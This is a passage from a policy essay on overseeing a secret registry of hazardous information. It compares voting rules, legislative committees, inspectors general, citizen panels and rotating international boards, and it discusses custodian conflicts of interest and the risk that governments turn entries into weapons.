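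The results depend heavily on the keepers making independent mistakes. If the 5 per cent error comes entirely from faulty briefings that mislead everyone at once, the chance of a wrongful release is 5 per cent under every rule in the table, including unanimity. Osterholm's complaint about the security briefing therefore matters as much as the vote count. The keepers should get evidence from more than one source and, like assessors, record their first opinions before any discussion.

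The wording of the question also determines what happens when keepers tie or miss a meeting. The entry stays secret if they have to vote for release, but secrecy ends if they have to vote to renew it. A registry can instead send tied votes to an independent reviewer. It can also require fewer votes for steps that would do less damage if they were wrong. For example, three of ten keepers might be enough to share an entry with one more vetted defender, while publication might need seven.

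Deciding who gets a vote is harder. Limiting the vote to people who could release the entry excludes nearly everyone it endangers. Bostrom and colleagues add that this limit can bias the result, because people who thought a technology was a bad idea may never have learned how to make it. A registry's board should therefore include people from outside the field that produced the hazard.

### Comparing the overseers

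Voting rules do not help if the custodian controls what the voters see. Mokrosinska considers this and party loyalty the central weaknesses of legislative committees. Members of the governing party may not want to embarrass their own ministers. In Germany, the majority and minority parties take turns chairing the committee that oversees the intelligence services. Mokrosinska also discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Heidi Kitrosser, in which a small group sees the information first and can vote to pass it to a larger group.

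Inspectors general, who audit US government agencies from within, can usually demand an agency's records on their own initiative. But they can only report and recommend, and the president can remove them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them at once.

Citizen panels have judged difficult science before. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a panel of residents whether Harvard should be allowed to do certain experiments with genetically altered organisms. After months of hearings, the panel recommended allowing the experiments with extra safeguards. It could question scientists openly because the research was not secret. A panel for a restricted registry would have to work with the registry's rules, summary figures and invented cases.

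The last option is an international board whose members serve for a few years. Rotation makes it harder for one country or profession to control the board, but it also increases the number of people who have read the registry. Ten permanent members would add the same 3 per cent chance of a leak over 30 years as ten outside reviewers. Replacing all ten every three years would raise that chance to about 15 per cent, if former members leak at the same rate as current ones.

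The table shows how a registry could use each body.

| Body | What it could see | What it could overrule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative committee | Summaries, and full entries for a few members | The custodian's rules and budget, through legislation | Party loyalty, and reliance on what the custodian provides |
| Inspector general | Everything, without notice | Nothing directly | The government may ignore or dismiss the inspector |
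| Citizen panel | The rules, public figures and invented cases | The criteria for secrecy, if the law allows it | It cannot check real entries |
| Rotating international board | Disputed entries, at the custodian's site | Individual decisions on access, secrecy and release | Governments may choose loyal members, and former members may leak |

No single body should do all of this. The best combination would probably give the citizen panel a say in the criteria and the international board the final word on disputed entries. An inspector would check that the board sees every dispute and report to legislators if it does not. The inspector should start from the complete index of entries, because someone who sees only the files the custodian selects cannot discover what is missing. If a national government refuses to let the international board overrule it, the board could still publish how many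 times the government rejected its advice.

### When a custodian could gain from an entry

Independent overseers matter most when the custodian could profit from its own decisions. Suppose it owned shares in a company that makes replacements for the faulty door lock. It could exaggerate the flaw to increase sales, or delay telling the company's competitors about it. A custodian with shares in a vaccine maker could do the same with a dangerous virus. The custodian, like its reviewers, should therefore hold no patents on defences that depend on the registry's entries, and no shares in the companies that make them. Those companies need to earn money, but they should have no vote on what stays secret.

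Early access can also be valuable. Because the US government keeps its list of partners who can use new AI models secret, competitors can't tell whether the list is fair or favours well-connected firms. A custodian that shares entries with companies should publish how it chooses them and let those it leaves out appeal to the board.

The conflict is worst when a government could turn an entry into a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention allows research for protective purposes, so officials could describe the early stages of a weapons programme as defence. The same secrecy that keeps the entry from terrorists would hide the programme from the public and other governments.

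A national custodian should hold its own armed forces to the same need-to-know rule as any other applicant and give them access only for defensive tasks. The international board should be able to inspect the access log, and any plan to build or test the hazard should need its approval. These rules cannot stop a determined government from copying a file stored on its own territory. A defence ministry should therefore not keep an entry that has an obvious military use. If nobody else can protect the full entry, the registry should hold only a pointer.
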